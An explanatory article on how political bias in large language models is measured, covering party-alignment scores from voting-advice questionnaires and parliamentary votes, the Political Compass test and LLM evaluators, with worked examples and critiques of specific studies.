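# How political bias in large language models is measured: party-alignment scores and LLM evaluators

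## What a measure of political bias compares, and with what

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a user's prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Political bias in such a model usually means a tendency to favour one political side in what it writes or chooses. Researchers, AI companies and newspapers have measured this tendency for several years, mainly in two ways. A party-alignment score expresses how closely the answers of the model being measured (the tested model) match the recorded positions of a real political party. The other method uses a second language model, called an LLM evaluator, judge or grader, to grade the tested model's text for political lean or fairness.

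Political bias scores now matter commercially in the United States, because an executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office's memo on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies that they may ask vendors for the results of bias tests. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has since dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording from its contract clause, in force since 19 October 2026, but kept the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). A day later, by contrast, a Pentagon memo reminded its buyers that compliance with the White House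 directives is mandatory and supplied contract templates, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Companies also publish their own scores. In November 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 94% for "even-handedness", according to *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025).

### From a question to a number

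All of these measures involve putting a question to the tested model, turning the answer into data, comparing the data with a reference, and reporting a number. The details of each step vary a lot. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that gave models political questionnaires, had them rate transcripts of US presidential debates, or told them to impersonate partisans and compared the result with their default answers. One study asked for limericks about politicians from different parties and analysed the sentiment of the verses.

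Take the minimum wage as an example, with an invented model and invented parties.

To compute a party-alignment score, a researcher compares a model's answers to political statements with the answers parties gave before the last election. For example, the researcher shows the model the statement "The government should raise the minimum wage" and allows only the replies agree, neutral and disagree, a format called forced choice. These replies are coded as 1, 0.5 and 0. The match with a party is 1 minus the distance between the model's code and the party's. If the model agrees, its match is 1 with the Workers' Party, which agreed, 0.5 with the Centre Party, which stayed neutral, and 0 with the Enterprise Party, which disagreed. One statement reveals very little, so the researcher averages the matches over thirty statements. If the matches with the Workers' Party add up to 21 and those with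 the Enterprise Party to 12, the model's scores are 70% and 40%.

Researchers using an LLM evaluator would more likely ask the model an open question, such as "Should the government raise the minimum wage?", and let it answer in its own words. Suppose the model writes two paragraphs about the incomes of low earners and one sentence about employers who might cut jobs. The researchers give this text to the evaluator with grading instructions, such as to rate it from −5 (strongly favours the left) to +5 (strongly favours the right), and the evaluator returns −2.

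The reference in that second calculation is the wording of the instructions, plus whatever sense of "balanced" the evaluator acquired in training; no party is involved. Suppose the same evaluator would give −1 to a balanced text. Then the zero point of the scale, meaning the score a balanced text receives from this evaluator, is −1, and the tested model's −2 is one point away from it instead of two. An error like this is evaluator bias if it depends on the text's political side, the party it names, or who wrote it, and it can't be detected from the −2 alone.

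The two methods can share steps. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), for example, takes its questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, but collects open-text answers. It then applies automatic stance detection, software that classifies a text as for or against a proposition. So a questionnaire doesn't always use forced choice, where the model must pick from fixed answers, and a measure that looks like a plain survey may use a language model or a simpler classifier.

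### Four things that go by the same name

Suppose the invented model still has a 70% match with the Workers' Party, but a fair evaluator finds its text on the minimum wage perfectly balanced. Whether the model is biased depends on what "biased" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

The positions a model picks under forced choice, such as "agree" or "disagree" on the minimum wage, are the easiest to collect. The text a model writes can also be slanted through the arguments it includes, the space it gives each one and the words it uses. A model can decline to take a side on the minimum wage and still use the supporters' term, "a living wage", for the higher figure throughout.

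Unequal treatment concerns how a model responds to different users. One person asks for a speech in favour of the increase and gets four strong paragraphs, while another asks for a speech against it and gets two weak ones with a warning attached. Each speech alone might look fine, and the fault shows only when somebody compares them. The opposite is even-handedness, which Anthropic describes, in the words Roytburg quotes, as treating competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis".

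Another kind of slant is the slant readers perceive. Only human readers can report it, and they may disagree. A supporter and an opponent of the increase can each find the same paragraph slanted against them.

Party-alignment scores mostly measure the positions a model takes. LLM evaluators grade the model's writing or its treatment of users, depending on their instructions, and at best their grades predict what readers would perceive.

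There is some evidence that the answer format alone can change the stance a model takes. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) gave models the same propositions as multiple-choice questions and as requests to write an opinion, pressing for a clear stance in both cases. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, took neither side in 1.9% of the multiple-choice cases and 8.7% of the free-text ones, and in free text it tended to disagree with the propositions.

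In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political tests and had them label 1,063 news articles on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. A model's position on the tests did not significantly predict its labelling errors. This is limited evidence against a link, because almost all the models sat in the same corner of the political map and their positions therefore varied little. Still, left-wing test answers are not enough reason to assume that a model will misjudge news in a left-wing direction.

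### Biased compared with what

In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the true value. Measuring political bias also requires a true value, usually taken to be neutrality, but there is no definition of political neutrality that all sides accept. For this reason, as Aldahoul and colleagues note, many political scientists avoid the term "bias" and speak of ideology, a pattern of expressed positions that one can describe without defining neutrality.

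On a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage, "neutral" could mean the midpoint between the two largest parties, the view of the median voter, the majority view among economists, or no answer at all. If 65% of voters want the increase and parliament is evenly split, a model that answers "agree" is mainstream compared with voters but left-leaning compared with parliament. Baselines can also change over time. If all the parties moved right before the next election, a model whose answers stayed the same would be further left relative to them.

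The US rules don't solve this problem. The neutrality principle in the executive order, as Vought restates it, forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them. This is largely a test of intent, and a score computed from outputs can show that a model leans relative to some reference but not that anyone intended it to. The purchasing agency's phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is no clearer. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people" (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

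The workable approach is to name a reference and report the distance from it, without treating the reference as the truth. Sakhawat and colleagues do this with their news articles. They take comparison labels from media-monitoring organisations and treat the labels as a proxy for institutional consensus, so they count a deviation as a difference from that consensus, not as an ideological error. The word "bias" is too common to drop, and it does little harm when researchers state what the bias is relative to.

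### Anchors: parties, votes and experts

An outside reference of this kind is an anchor. Party-alignment scores use the positions of political parties as their anchor, and the most convenient source for these is the voting advice questionnaire. Before an election, the organisers put a set of policy statements to parties or candidates and publish the replies. Voters then respond to the same statements to see who is closest to them. Wahl-O-Mat in Germany and Smartvote in Switzerland are well-known examples. A researcher can put the statements to a model almost unchanged and compare its answers with the published replies. The weakness is that parties write these replies during a campaign, knowing that voters will see them.

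Recorded votes in a legislature show how politicians acted on actual decisions. They are a noisy measure of politicians' beliefs, since a member may follow the party line against personal conviction or oppose a bill for tactical reasons.

Expert ratings assign a position to a party as a whole. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which has run since 1999, is the longest-running such survey for Europe. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2024 wave, in which 609 political scientists rated 279 parties in 31 countries, an average of about twenty experts per country. Researchers have started to estimate party positions with language models as well, but Rovny and colleagues point out that the Chapel Hill ratings are still the standard check on those estimates.

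The Chapel Hill Expert Survey's two main axes appear throughout work on language models. The economic left-right axis covers questions such as taxes, public spending and the minimum wage. The other axis is GAL-TAN, which stands for Green/Alternative/Libertarian versus Traditional/Authoritarian/Nationalist (*Chapel Hill Expert Survey Trend File, 1999-2019*, 2022). It covers social and cultural conflicts, with Green parties near the GAL end and the radical right at the TAN end.

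A single left-right axis is not enough, because parties combine economic and cultural positions in different ways. Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, which split from an established left party, can count as far left on economics and far right on culture. The Rassemblement National in France, Vox in Spain and the Alternative für Deutschland in Germany all belong to the radical right, but the Rassemblement National takes vaguely centre-left economic positions, while the other two are economically right-wing.

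A model can hold left-wing views on wages and conservative views on culture. If a study averages the economic and cultural axes into a single left-right score, that model can get the same centrist score as one with moderate views on everything. The mix of questions also partly determines which leaning a study can find, since a question about the minimum wage, for example, tests only the economic axis.

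### The Political Compass test

Much of the early work used the Political Compass test rather than any of these anchors. The test is a quiz on a website that the journalist Wayne Brittenden launched in 2000. The respondent answers each of 62 propositions with strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The site converts the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. Both run from −10 to +10, and together they give a point on a square map.

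Lott, a journalist whose site *Tracking AI* gives chatbots the test every day, calls it "kind of the default framework for measuring beliefs." He likes that the questions have not changed for decades, which makes it easy to follow a model over time. A typical item on his site is "The businessperson and the manufacturer are more important than the writer and the artist." His prompt tells the chatbot to reply with only one of the four choices and encourages it to add a short justification. If the chatbot refuses, the site asks again, up to ten times. If it still gets no answer, it scores the chatbot's most recent answer from an earlier day, so a point on the daily chart can include answers the model refused to give that day.

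Researchers also had practical reasons to favor the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed answers lose much of the content of an open reply, but its experiments involved millions of responses, and generating free text for all of them would have taken too much computation. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports about 3,000 runs of the test on models that its authors had trained further on eight datasets, and finds that the type of dataset had no significant effect.

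The results are broadly consistent. Sakhawat and colleagues found that 96.3% of models fell in the libertarian-left quadrant. They also tested seven of the models with ten different introductions to the questions. Among those seven, the choice of model accounted for well over 90% of the variation in both scores, and the introduction for less than 1%.

What the scores mean is less clear. The economic axis agreed closely with its counterparts on two other online tests, with correlations of about 0.92 and 0.91 (1 would be perfect agreement). The social axis did not match its label, since it had a correlation of 0.72 with cultural progressivism but only 0.03 with a separate measure of attitudes to authority. A model with a strongly "libertarian" score may simply be giving progressive answers on culture, whatever its answers about state power.

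A larger problem is that the test isn't tied to any real party system. The makers of the Political Compass present this as a strength. They advertise its "universality", claim that it profiles political personalities "applicable to all democracies", and dismiss critics who want them to "narrow the actual parameters" in line with current politics. But the map's zero point comes from the 62 propositions and a scoring formula the makers have not published, rather than from the centre of the Bundestag, the US Congress or any electorate. If a model scores −4 on economics, the test can't show whether that puts it beside Germany's Social Democrats, well to their left, or somewhere no German party stands.

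## Scoring agreement with parties' answers to election questionnaires

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat can show whether a model's positions are close to those of the Social Democrats or well to their left, because the party has answered the same statements. The Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (bpb), a federal agency for civic education, has run this voting advice questionnaire since 2002. Every edition since 2009 has had 38 statements, according to bpb's *Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*. The edition for the 2025 federal election included statements on a general speed limit on motorways, a return to nuclear power and a minimum wage of 15 euros.

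A team of political scientists, educators, statisticians and young voters draws up the statements. Parties and voters choose among agree, neutral and disagree. Parties can add a short justification, and voters can skip a statement or count it double. To score a language model, researchers have it answer the statements in place of a voter.

### Two points, one point or none

The bpb's calculation sheet, *Rechenmodell* (2022), gives a user 2 points with a party for the same answer, 1 point if only one of them is neutral, and 0 points if one agrees and the other disagrees. The score is the total divided by the maximum possible. A 2014 sheet, *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat*, has the same point values, so scores from different elections at least share a formula.

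Suppose a model answers four statements and two invented parties have answered them too:

| Statement | Model | Party A | Points with A | Party B | Points with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | agree | 2 | disagree | 0 |
| 2 | neutral | agree | 1 | neutral | 2 |
| 3 | disagree | disagree | 2 | agree | 0 |
| 4 | agree | disagree | 0 | agree | 2 |
| Total | | | 5 of 8 | | 4 of 8 |

The model's party-alignment score is 62.5% with Party A and 50% with Party B.

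A statement that the user counts double is worth 4, 2 or 0 points, and a skipped statement is left out of both the party's points and the maximum. In bpb's example, the user skips two of the 38 statements and doubles seven, so the maximum is 86 points. One party gets 29 points, or 33.7%. Without the double weights, the same answers would give it 27 of 72 points, or 37.5%, so weighted and unweighted scores are not quite interchangeable.

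Most of the studies leave out the weights and average 1 minus the distance between the model's code and the party's, as in the minimum-wage example. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) code yes as 0, neutral as 1 and no as 2, so they halve the distance before subtracting it from 1.

For Party A this is (1 + ½ + 1 + 0) / 4, which is 62.5% again. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, which gives the same result. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024) entered the models' answers into the Wahl-O-Mat itself. Only Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, 2025) kept the double weights, and they asked GPT-4o for its weighting as well as its opinions.

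Counting a neutral answer as half a match is one possible convention. If only identical answers counted, Parties A and B would tie at two matches out of four. The Swiss questionnaire Smartvote (2026) adds up the distances between answers, much as the Wahl-O-Mat does. Another Smartvote method sheet describes squaring the distances before adding them and then taking the square root of the sum, which would change the 62.5% and 50% above to about 44% and 29%.

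### What a neutral answer is worth

A model that answers neutral to every statement agrees more with parties that were neutral more often. In the example, such a model would get 4 of 8 points with Party A but 5 of 8 with Party B, because B was neutral on one statement. In general, its score with a party is 50% plus half the share of statements on which that party was neutral. It would score about 58% with a party that was neutral on 6 of 38 statements.

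Exler and colleagues found a very similar case in Mistral 7B, a small French model that answered neutral to all but three of the English statements. Its scores ranged only from 51% with the liberal FDP to 59% with the ÖDP, a small ecological party. That ranking mostly reflects how often each party answered neutral, so it is poor evidence of Mistral's political leaning. Rettenberger and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, also kept answering neutral in English. They got no scores for it because the Wahl-O-Mat can't estimate a match from consistently neutral answers.

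The scores also depend on how researchers treat refusals. Batzner and colleagues record refusals and balanced answers as neutral, whereas bpb leaves out any statement that a voter skips. Suppose the model in the example had refused to answer statement 2. If the researcher codes the refusal as neutral, the scores stay at 62.5% and 50%. If the researcher drops the statement, they become 4 of 6 and 2 of 6, or 67% and 33%, and Party A's lead grows from 12.5 to about 33 percentage points.

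Researchers often press the model for a stance to avoid refusals. Rettenberger and colleagues told their models to be "an honest bot" with opinions. They also placed the words "My opinion in one word:" after the marker that ends the user's input, so that the model would treat them as its own and finish the line. Dormuth and colleagues had to tell DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, to play the role of a voter. Without that instruction, it replied that it was neutral because an AI cannot give personal opinions.

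DeepSeek V3 scored 86.3% agreement with the Social Democrats when playing the role of a voter. If the researchers had accepted its default reply and coded it as neutral every time, it would have scored 50% or somewhat more with every party. Both scores would follow the formula correctly, but the 86.3% describes a model playing a voter. The role can affect the score considerably. When Batzner and colleagues introduced the user to GPT-3.5 as Friedrich Merz, then leader of the centre-right CDU/CSU in parliament, the model's agreement with his party rose by 8.7 percentage points.

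*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the use of language models in German public administration, avoids the problem by testing whether models know the parties' Wahl-O-Mat answers, without asking for the models' own stances. In the published version of GermanPartiesQA, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) report that models had limited success in stating the parties' positions, particularly those of centrist parties. Dormuth and colleagues tested Wahl.Chat, a chatbot built to explain party programmes to voters, and found that its account of a party's position differed from the party's own Wahl-O-Mat answer in 25% of cases.

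The researcher typically shows the model a statement without naming any party, so a party-alignment score doesn't depend on the model knowing the parties' positions. A high match with the Greens means only that the model gave mostly the same answers as the Greens. It isn't evidence that the model would recommend the Greens to a voter.

### Closer to the left than to the right

The studies agree on the broad pattern. Batzner and colleagues used the most statements, 418 from ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023, and put each to six commercial models ten times. Dormuth and colleagues gave the 38 statements from the 2025 federal election to three models, five times each. Exler and colleagues gave the same 38 statements, in German and in English translation, to seven models whose weights anyone can download. Some of the results are below, in per cent, with the German-language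 scores for Exler and colleagues.

| Model and study | Left Party | Greens | SPD | FDP | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Batzner and colleagues | 67.3 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 36.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Batzner and colleagues | 61.0 | 64.7 | 61.7 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o, Dormuth and colleagues | 80.7 | 79.6 | 75.3 | 40.6 | 47.5 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek V3, Dormuth and colleagues | 77.5 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 25.4 |
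| Llama 3 70B, Exler and colleagues | 77.6 | 73.7 | 65.8 | 40.8 | 39.5 | 26.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Exler and colleagues | 59.2 | 57.9 | 63.2 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 50.0 |

The SPD are the Social Democrats and the AfD is the far-right Alternative für Deutschland. Every model in the table agrees more with each of the three left-of-centre parties than with any of the other three, and least with the AfD. Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, which combines left-wing economics with conservative cultural positions, scored in between, averaging 63% across the three models that Dormuth and colleagues tested.

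The models behind these percentages date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues point out that a bias profile can go out of date quickly because companies often update commercial models without telling users. They compared four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and the newer ones appeared less left-leaning. Batzner and colleagues had found the opposite in 2024, when the more powerful models from OpenAI and from Cohere, a Canadian company, agreed more with the left than their predecessors did.

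Exler and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion about size, stating in their title that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored further left. Another possible explanation is that small models often answer neutral or more or less at random. Such a model will score close to 50% with every party and look moderate without holding moderate positions.

Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B allow a partial check, because neither gave any neutral answers in English. The 70B model still agreed more than the 8B model with the Left Party (79% against 63%) and less with the AfD (25% against 38%). So neutral answers don't explain the whole effect, at least in this pair, although random answers from the smaller model might explain it.

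The language of the statements also affected the answers, but not consistently. Rettenberger and colleagues tested five models on 38 statements from the 2024 European election and found far more neutral answers in English than in German. A year later, Exler and colleagues, a team that included all three of the earlier researchers, found about seven more neutral answers per model in German than in English. Their tests included all five of the earlier models, but the statements and the required answer format had changed, and either could explain the reversal. Neither study alone is enough to conclude that models are more cautious in one language than in the other.

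### From party scores to one left-right number

Party scores are hard to compare across models, so both teams also converted them into seats in a theoretical parliament. Rettenberger and colleagues divided each party's average alignment by the sum for all 14 parties in their comparison and multiplied this share by 720, the number of seats in the European Parliament. They then sorted the parties into their parliamentary groups. The Greens/EFA group got 280 seats and the Social Democrats' group got 51.

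The Greens/EFA total is so large partly because it combines five German parties, among them the Pirates and a satirical party, while the SPD was the only German party in its group. The Left Party, also alone in its group, got 61 seats, more than the SPD. A group gains seats in this calculation whenever another small party joins it, even if the models' answers stay the same.

Exler and colleagues also converted the seats into a position on a line. They gave the five parties evenly spaced values in the order they sit in the Bundestag: −1 for the Left Party, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. A model's score is the average of these values, weighted by the seats each party would get from the model's alignments. With English statements, Llama 3 70B agreed 79% with the Left Party, 70% each with the SPD and the Greens, 38% with the CDU/CSU and 25% with the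 AfD, which gives a score of about −0.25.

Exler and colleagues report an average distance from zero of 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for those with 70 billion, always to the left.

The Greens sit in the middle of the five parties on this scale, so a model that agreed completely with the Greens and 50% with every other party would score exactly 0. Scores also cluster near the centre because even a party that a model mostly disagrees with gets a fair number of seats. Exler and colleagues note that the real Bundestag lies to the right of centre on the same scale, but the comparison is shaky because most voters choose one party, while a model's "votes" go to all five in proportion to how much it agrees with each.

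The score can also change when the set of parties changes, even if the model's answers stay the same. Take three parties at −1, 0 and +1, and a model that agrees with them 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. Its score is (−60 + 0 + 40) / 150, or about −0.13. If the party on the right fails to get into parliament and is dropped from the calculation, while the other two stay at −1 and 0, the score becomes (−60 + 0) / 110, or about −0.55, which makes the model appear further left.

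If the researcher instead spaces the remaining parties out again from −1 to +1, as the procedure of Exler and colleagues implies, the score is (−60 + 50) / 110, or about −0.09, and the same event makes the model look slightly more moderate. Exler and colleagues acknowledge that the parliament can influence the score "without the LLM changing its political preferences."

The effect of parliament's composition on the score isn't always large. The score excludes the FDP because it has no seats in the current Bundestag. Adding it between the Greens and the CDU/CSU and spacing the six parties evenly would leave the score of Llama 3 70B at about −0.25. But a single published score doesn't show how much of it comes from the composition of the parliament, so comparing scores across elections also requires the underlying party scores.

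### Whether 38 statements are enough

Sampling error alone makes a score based on the 38 statements imprecise. If the statements were a random sample of political issues, and each answer either matched the party's or didn't, a score of 75% would have a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. With the 418 statements of GermanPartiesQA, the margin would be about 4 points. The spread between repeated runs fits this pattern. GPT-4o's agreement with the Left Party had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over the five runs by Dormuth and colleagues. Batzner and colleagues, who used 11 times as many statements, found no standard deviation above 1.4 points in their runs without a politician's persona.

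A better test compares the same model's results on different questionnaires. Llama 3 70B's agreement with the Greens was 88% on the German statements for the European election and 74% on those for the federal election a year later. In English, it fell from 87% to 70%. Dormuth and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed most with the Left Party, while Batzner and colleagues found that it agreed most with the Greens, and less with the Left Party than with the SPD. The prompts also differed, so the choice of statements may not be the only cause. The gap between the left-of-centre parties and the AfD was still at least 30 points in all these cases.

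Thirty-eight statements are enough to support the claim that a model's forced-choice answers were much closer to the Greens' than to the AfD's, but not to rank the Left Party, the Greens and the SPD, whose scores often lie within a few points of each other. They are also too few for some of the finer comparisons between models. Exler and colleagues, for instance, see no sign that a model's country of origin matters, but they base this on only one model per country, the American s1 and the Chinese DeepSeek R1, which lay 1.8 points apart on the study's left-right scale. If s1 changed its answer in both languages on one statement that the three left-of-centre parties support and the other two reject, its score would move by about 2.7 points under the study's formula.

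The Wahl-O-Mat's statements are not a random sample of political questions, and running the test more times doesn't change that. The tool is meant to help voters tell parties apart, and HHU, the university in Düsseldorf, describes its content as what is essential and distinguishable about the parties. Issues on which all the parties agree are of little use for this purpose. A 27% match with the AfD therefore doesn't mean that a model disagrees with the party on three quarters of all political questions, since the questionnaire concentrates on disputed ones.

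The wording of the 2025 edition may also have favoured the parties then in government. Eleven of its 38 statements ask whether something should continue as before, such as military support for Ukraine or state funding for renewable energy. A model that tends to favour existing law, perhaps because its training data describe existing law as normal, would agree with many of these. It could then score closer to the SPD and the Greens, who had governed since 2021, even without a left-wing preference. None of the studies separates this tendency from a political preference, but a researcher could do so by rewording the statements so that agreement means supporting change.

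Several teams have found similar results with the 2025 edition, but this does little to rule out bias in the selection of statements. Exler and colleagues, Dormuth and colleagues, and Kurtulus and Kruspe, who tested ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, all used the same 38 statements, so if the selection favours one side, it does so in all three studies. GermanPartiesQA is stronger evidence because its statements come from eleven questionnaires, but these share a publisher and a purpose. Another kind of questionnaire could still give different results, as *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) suggests for models asked to vote on real Swiss referendums.

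## Comparing a model's votes with those of parties, legislators and judges

Parliaments vote on far more proposals than an election questionnaire can hold, and nobody picks these proposals to help voters tell the parties apart. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used such proposals to compute party-alignment scores for the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The Dutch benchmark contains 2,701 motions from 2022 to 2024 and the votes of 15 parties, the Norwegian one 10,584 motions and nine parties, and the Spanish one 2,480 proposals and ten parties.

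### From a motion to a score

A member of parliament uses a motion to ask the government to do something or to put a view on record. *Stemmingen moties Europese top van 14 en 15 december 2023* (2023), an official record from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, contains a typical example about the EU's multi-year budget. The sponsor first argues that the end of a European Commission's term, just before elections, is a bad time for an increase. The sponsor then asks the government to press for a smaller or at most unchanged budget, and to pay for aid to Ukraine from existing funds as far as possible.

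Chen and colleagues showed the models only each motion's requests, called the operative clauses, because the reasons that precede them often contain persuasive language. They told each model to vote on the motion and reply only with "for" or "against". For Spain, where deputies may abstain, they allowed the models to abstain too. They compared each model's votes with each party's. However, the parties voted on the full text, and a party may vote against a motion whose requests it supports because it dislikes the reasoning.

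Chen and colleagues also had to define how each party voted. For Spain, they reduced more than 270,000 individual votes to the majority position within each party. Two Dutch parties, GroenLinks and the Labour party PvdA, merged during the period, so the researchers coded their joint vote as 0 whenever the two had disagreed. For NSC, which Pieter Omtzigt founded partway through the period, they filled in the missing earlier votes with Omtzigt's own.

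Sampling error is much smaller with this many motions than with a questionnaire. The margin of error for 2,701 motions would be under 2 points, on the same assumptions that gave about 14 points for the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements. The real margin is larger, because members often submit several similar motions in one debate.

Chen and colleagues also argue that their benchmarks reduce selection bias because they include every motion from the chosen period. But the Dutch benchmark's 2,701 motions can hardly be all those from a period that includes the whole of 2023, since Vorsteveld (2023), in *A Divided House*, counted 15,351 motions in the 2017–2021 parliamentary term, or about 3,800 a year. Any omissions matter little if the team's software missed motions at random, but they introduce selection bias if it missed particular debates.

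The results resemble those from the German questionnaires. In the Netherlands, the models agreed most with the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, the merged GroenLinks-PvdA and the minority-rights party DENK. They agreed least with the far-right PVV and Forum voor Democratie (FvD). In Norway, they agreed most with the far-left Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens, and least with the Conservatives and the right-wing populist Progress Party. In Spain, they sided mostly with left-wing parties and rarely with the conservative PP or the far-right Vox. When Chen and colleagues reworded the voting prompt for the Dutch and Norwegian motions, the smaller models changed some votes, but the overall pattern remained.

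Most of the models were small or old even when the study appeared in January 2026. Six were general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and two more specialised in Norwegian and Spanish. The only commercial models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The study is therefore better evidence about how the method works than about the political leanings of current chatbots.

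### Votes for reasons other than policy

A party's vote also depends on whether it is in government. Hix and Noury (2016), in *Government‐opposition or left‐right?*, studied recorded votes in 16 legislatures and found that government and opposition interests usually influenced voting more than policy positions did. They found exceptions in presidential systems with coalition governments and parliamentary systems with minority governments. Norway has usually had minority governments, so votes in its parliament may reflect policy positions more closely.

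For the Netherlands, Vorsteveld found that parties far apart on the left-right axis voted together less often, and that two coalition parties were more likely to vote together than a coalition party and an opposition party. Opposition parties sponsored about two thirds of the proposals, and votes on their proposals split the coalition from the opposition more sharply than votes on the coalition's own proposals did.

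Some votes reveal more about a model's political position than others, as two from 2023 show. In the first, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the Socialist Party, GroenLinks and PvdA joined the PVV and FvD in supporting a motion, which the governing parties helped to defeat. A model that votes "for" moves closer to both the far left and the far right. In the second, from the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Uitslag van de verkiezingen voor de Provinciale Staten* (2023), Omtzigt and six groups on the right, including the PVV and FvD, voted in favour, while the left, the centre and the two large centre-right parties voted against. A plain agreement score counts the two votes equally, although the second is much better evidence of where a model stands.

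### Placing models on the Chapel Hill map

Chen and colleagues also converted the votes into positions on the Chapel Hill Expert Survey's economic and GAL-TAN axes. The procedure uses a table of votes, with one row per party and one column per motion, and the experts' two ratings of each party. Partial least squares, a statistical method, then finds weighted combinations of votes that rise and fall with the ratings. A motion that only parties at the TAN end supported gets a weight towards TAN, while one that split the parties in a way unrelated to their GAL-TAN ratings gets little weight on that axis.

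Principal component analysis, the more common method, finds the combination of votes that separates the parties most. In a parliament where the coalition usually votes as a bloc, that combination could reflect whether a party is in government rather than its ideology. Partial least squares is a sensible choice here because it uses the experts' ratings to isolate the ideological part of the votes.

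To check the result, Chen and colleagues left out one party at a time, fitted the weights on the others and predicted the missing party's ratings from its votes. The predictions explained 81% to 97% of the variance in the ratings. They then applied the same weights to each model's votes to get its position. Because they fitted the weights only on parties, adding or removing a model can't change the other positions. Ridge regression, a different technique, gave the models very similar positions.

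The check is less reassuring than the percentages suggest, because it covers only parties. There are at most 15 parties in the Netherlands and nine in Norway, but thousands of votes, so many different sets of weights would reproduce the experts' ratings perfectly. Parties' positions on different issues also tend to go together. If the parties that want less immigration also vote against climate measures, the method can use climate votes to predict a party's position on immigration, and it will usually be right even for a party that was not used to fit the weights.

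A model may combine positions in ways that no party does, and the same weights can then misplace it. Ridge regression relies on the same few parties, so its agreement doesn't show that the placement is right. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* uses a broader base, building its political space from the answers of 184 Swiss legislators.

The map also places inconsistent voters closer to the middle. In an invented parliament, a progressive party at 2 on GAL-TAN and a traditional party at 8 vote against each other on all ten motions. The progressive party supports six and the traditional party supports the other four. In this simple case, partial least squares puts a voter at 5 + 6 × (a − 0.5), where a is the share of motions on which the voter agrees with the traditional party.

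| Invented voter | Agreement with progressive party | Agreement with traditional party | Position on GAL-TAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the progressive party | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| Usually sides with the progressive party | 70% | 30% | 3.8 |
| Always votes "for" | 60% | 40% | 4.4 |
| Votes at random | about 50% | about 50% | about 5 |

The random voter lands halfway between the parties on average and so looks moderate, just as random answers to a questionnaire do. The voter who always votes "for" lands slightly on the progressive side only because more of the motions were progressive. With eight progressive motions instead of six, this voter would land at 3.2. In a real parliament, with more parties and some motions more popular than others, the random voter can land somewhat away from the parties' average, but its position still depends only on the motions and the parties.

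For the Netherlands, the models agreed most with left-progressive parties, yet the map places the models at about 5 to 6 on the 0-to-10 GAL-TAN scale. That is close to DENK and two Christian democratic parties, the CDA and the ChristenUnie, whereas GroenLinks-PvdA and the Party for the Animals are at about 1 to 2. On the economic axis, the models range from about 4 to 6. Chen and colleagues call this range centre-left, although it is centred on the midpoint.

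DENK explains a little of the mismatch, since it is one of the parties the models agreed with most and the map places it near them. The pull towards the middle could explain much of the rest. An agreement score identifies the party closest to a model, even if the model matches that party on only 60% of motions and the others on 50%. The map also reflects how consistently the model sides with that party, so a model can agree most with the most progressive party in parliament and still land near the centre.

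Chen and colleagues could test this explanation by adding two invented voters to each map, one that votes at random and one that always votes "for". If the Dutch models landed beside the random voter, their position would be a sign of inconsistency, and it would be wrong to call them culturally moderate.

In Norway, the models were much closer to the progressive parties. In Spain, they formed an almost straight diagonal line between the moderate left and the centre, nearest to the social democratic PSOE and two Catalan parties. This pattern would be expected if a single left-right divide dominated the Spanish votes and the models differed mainly in how consistently they followed it.

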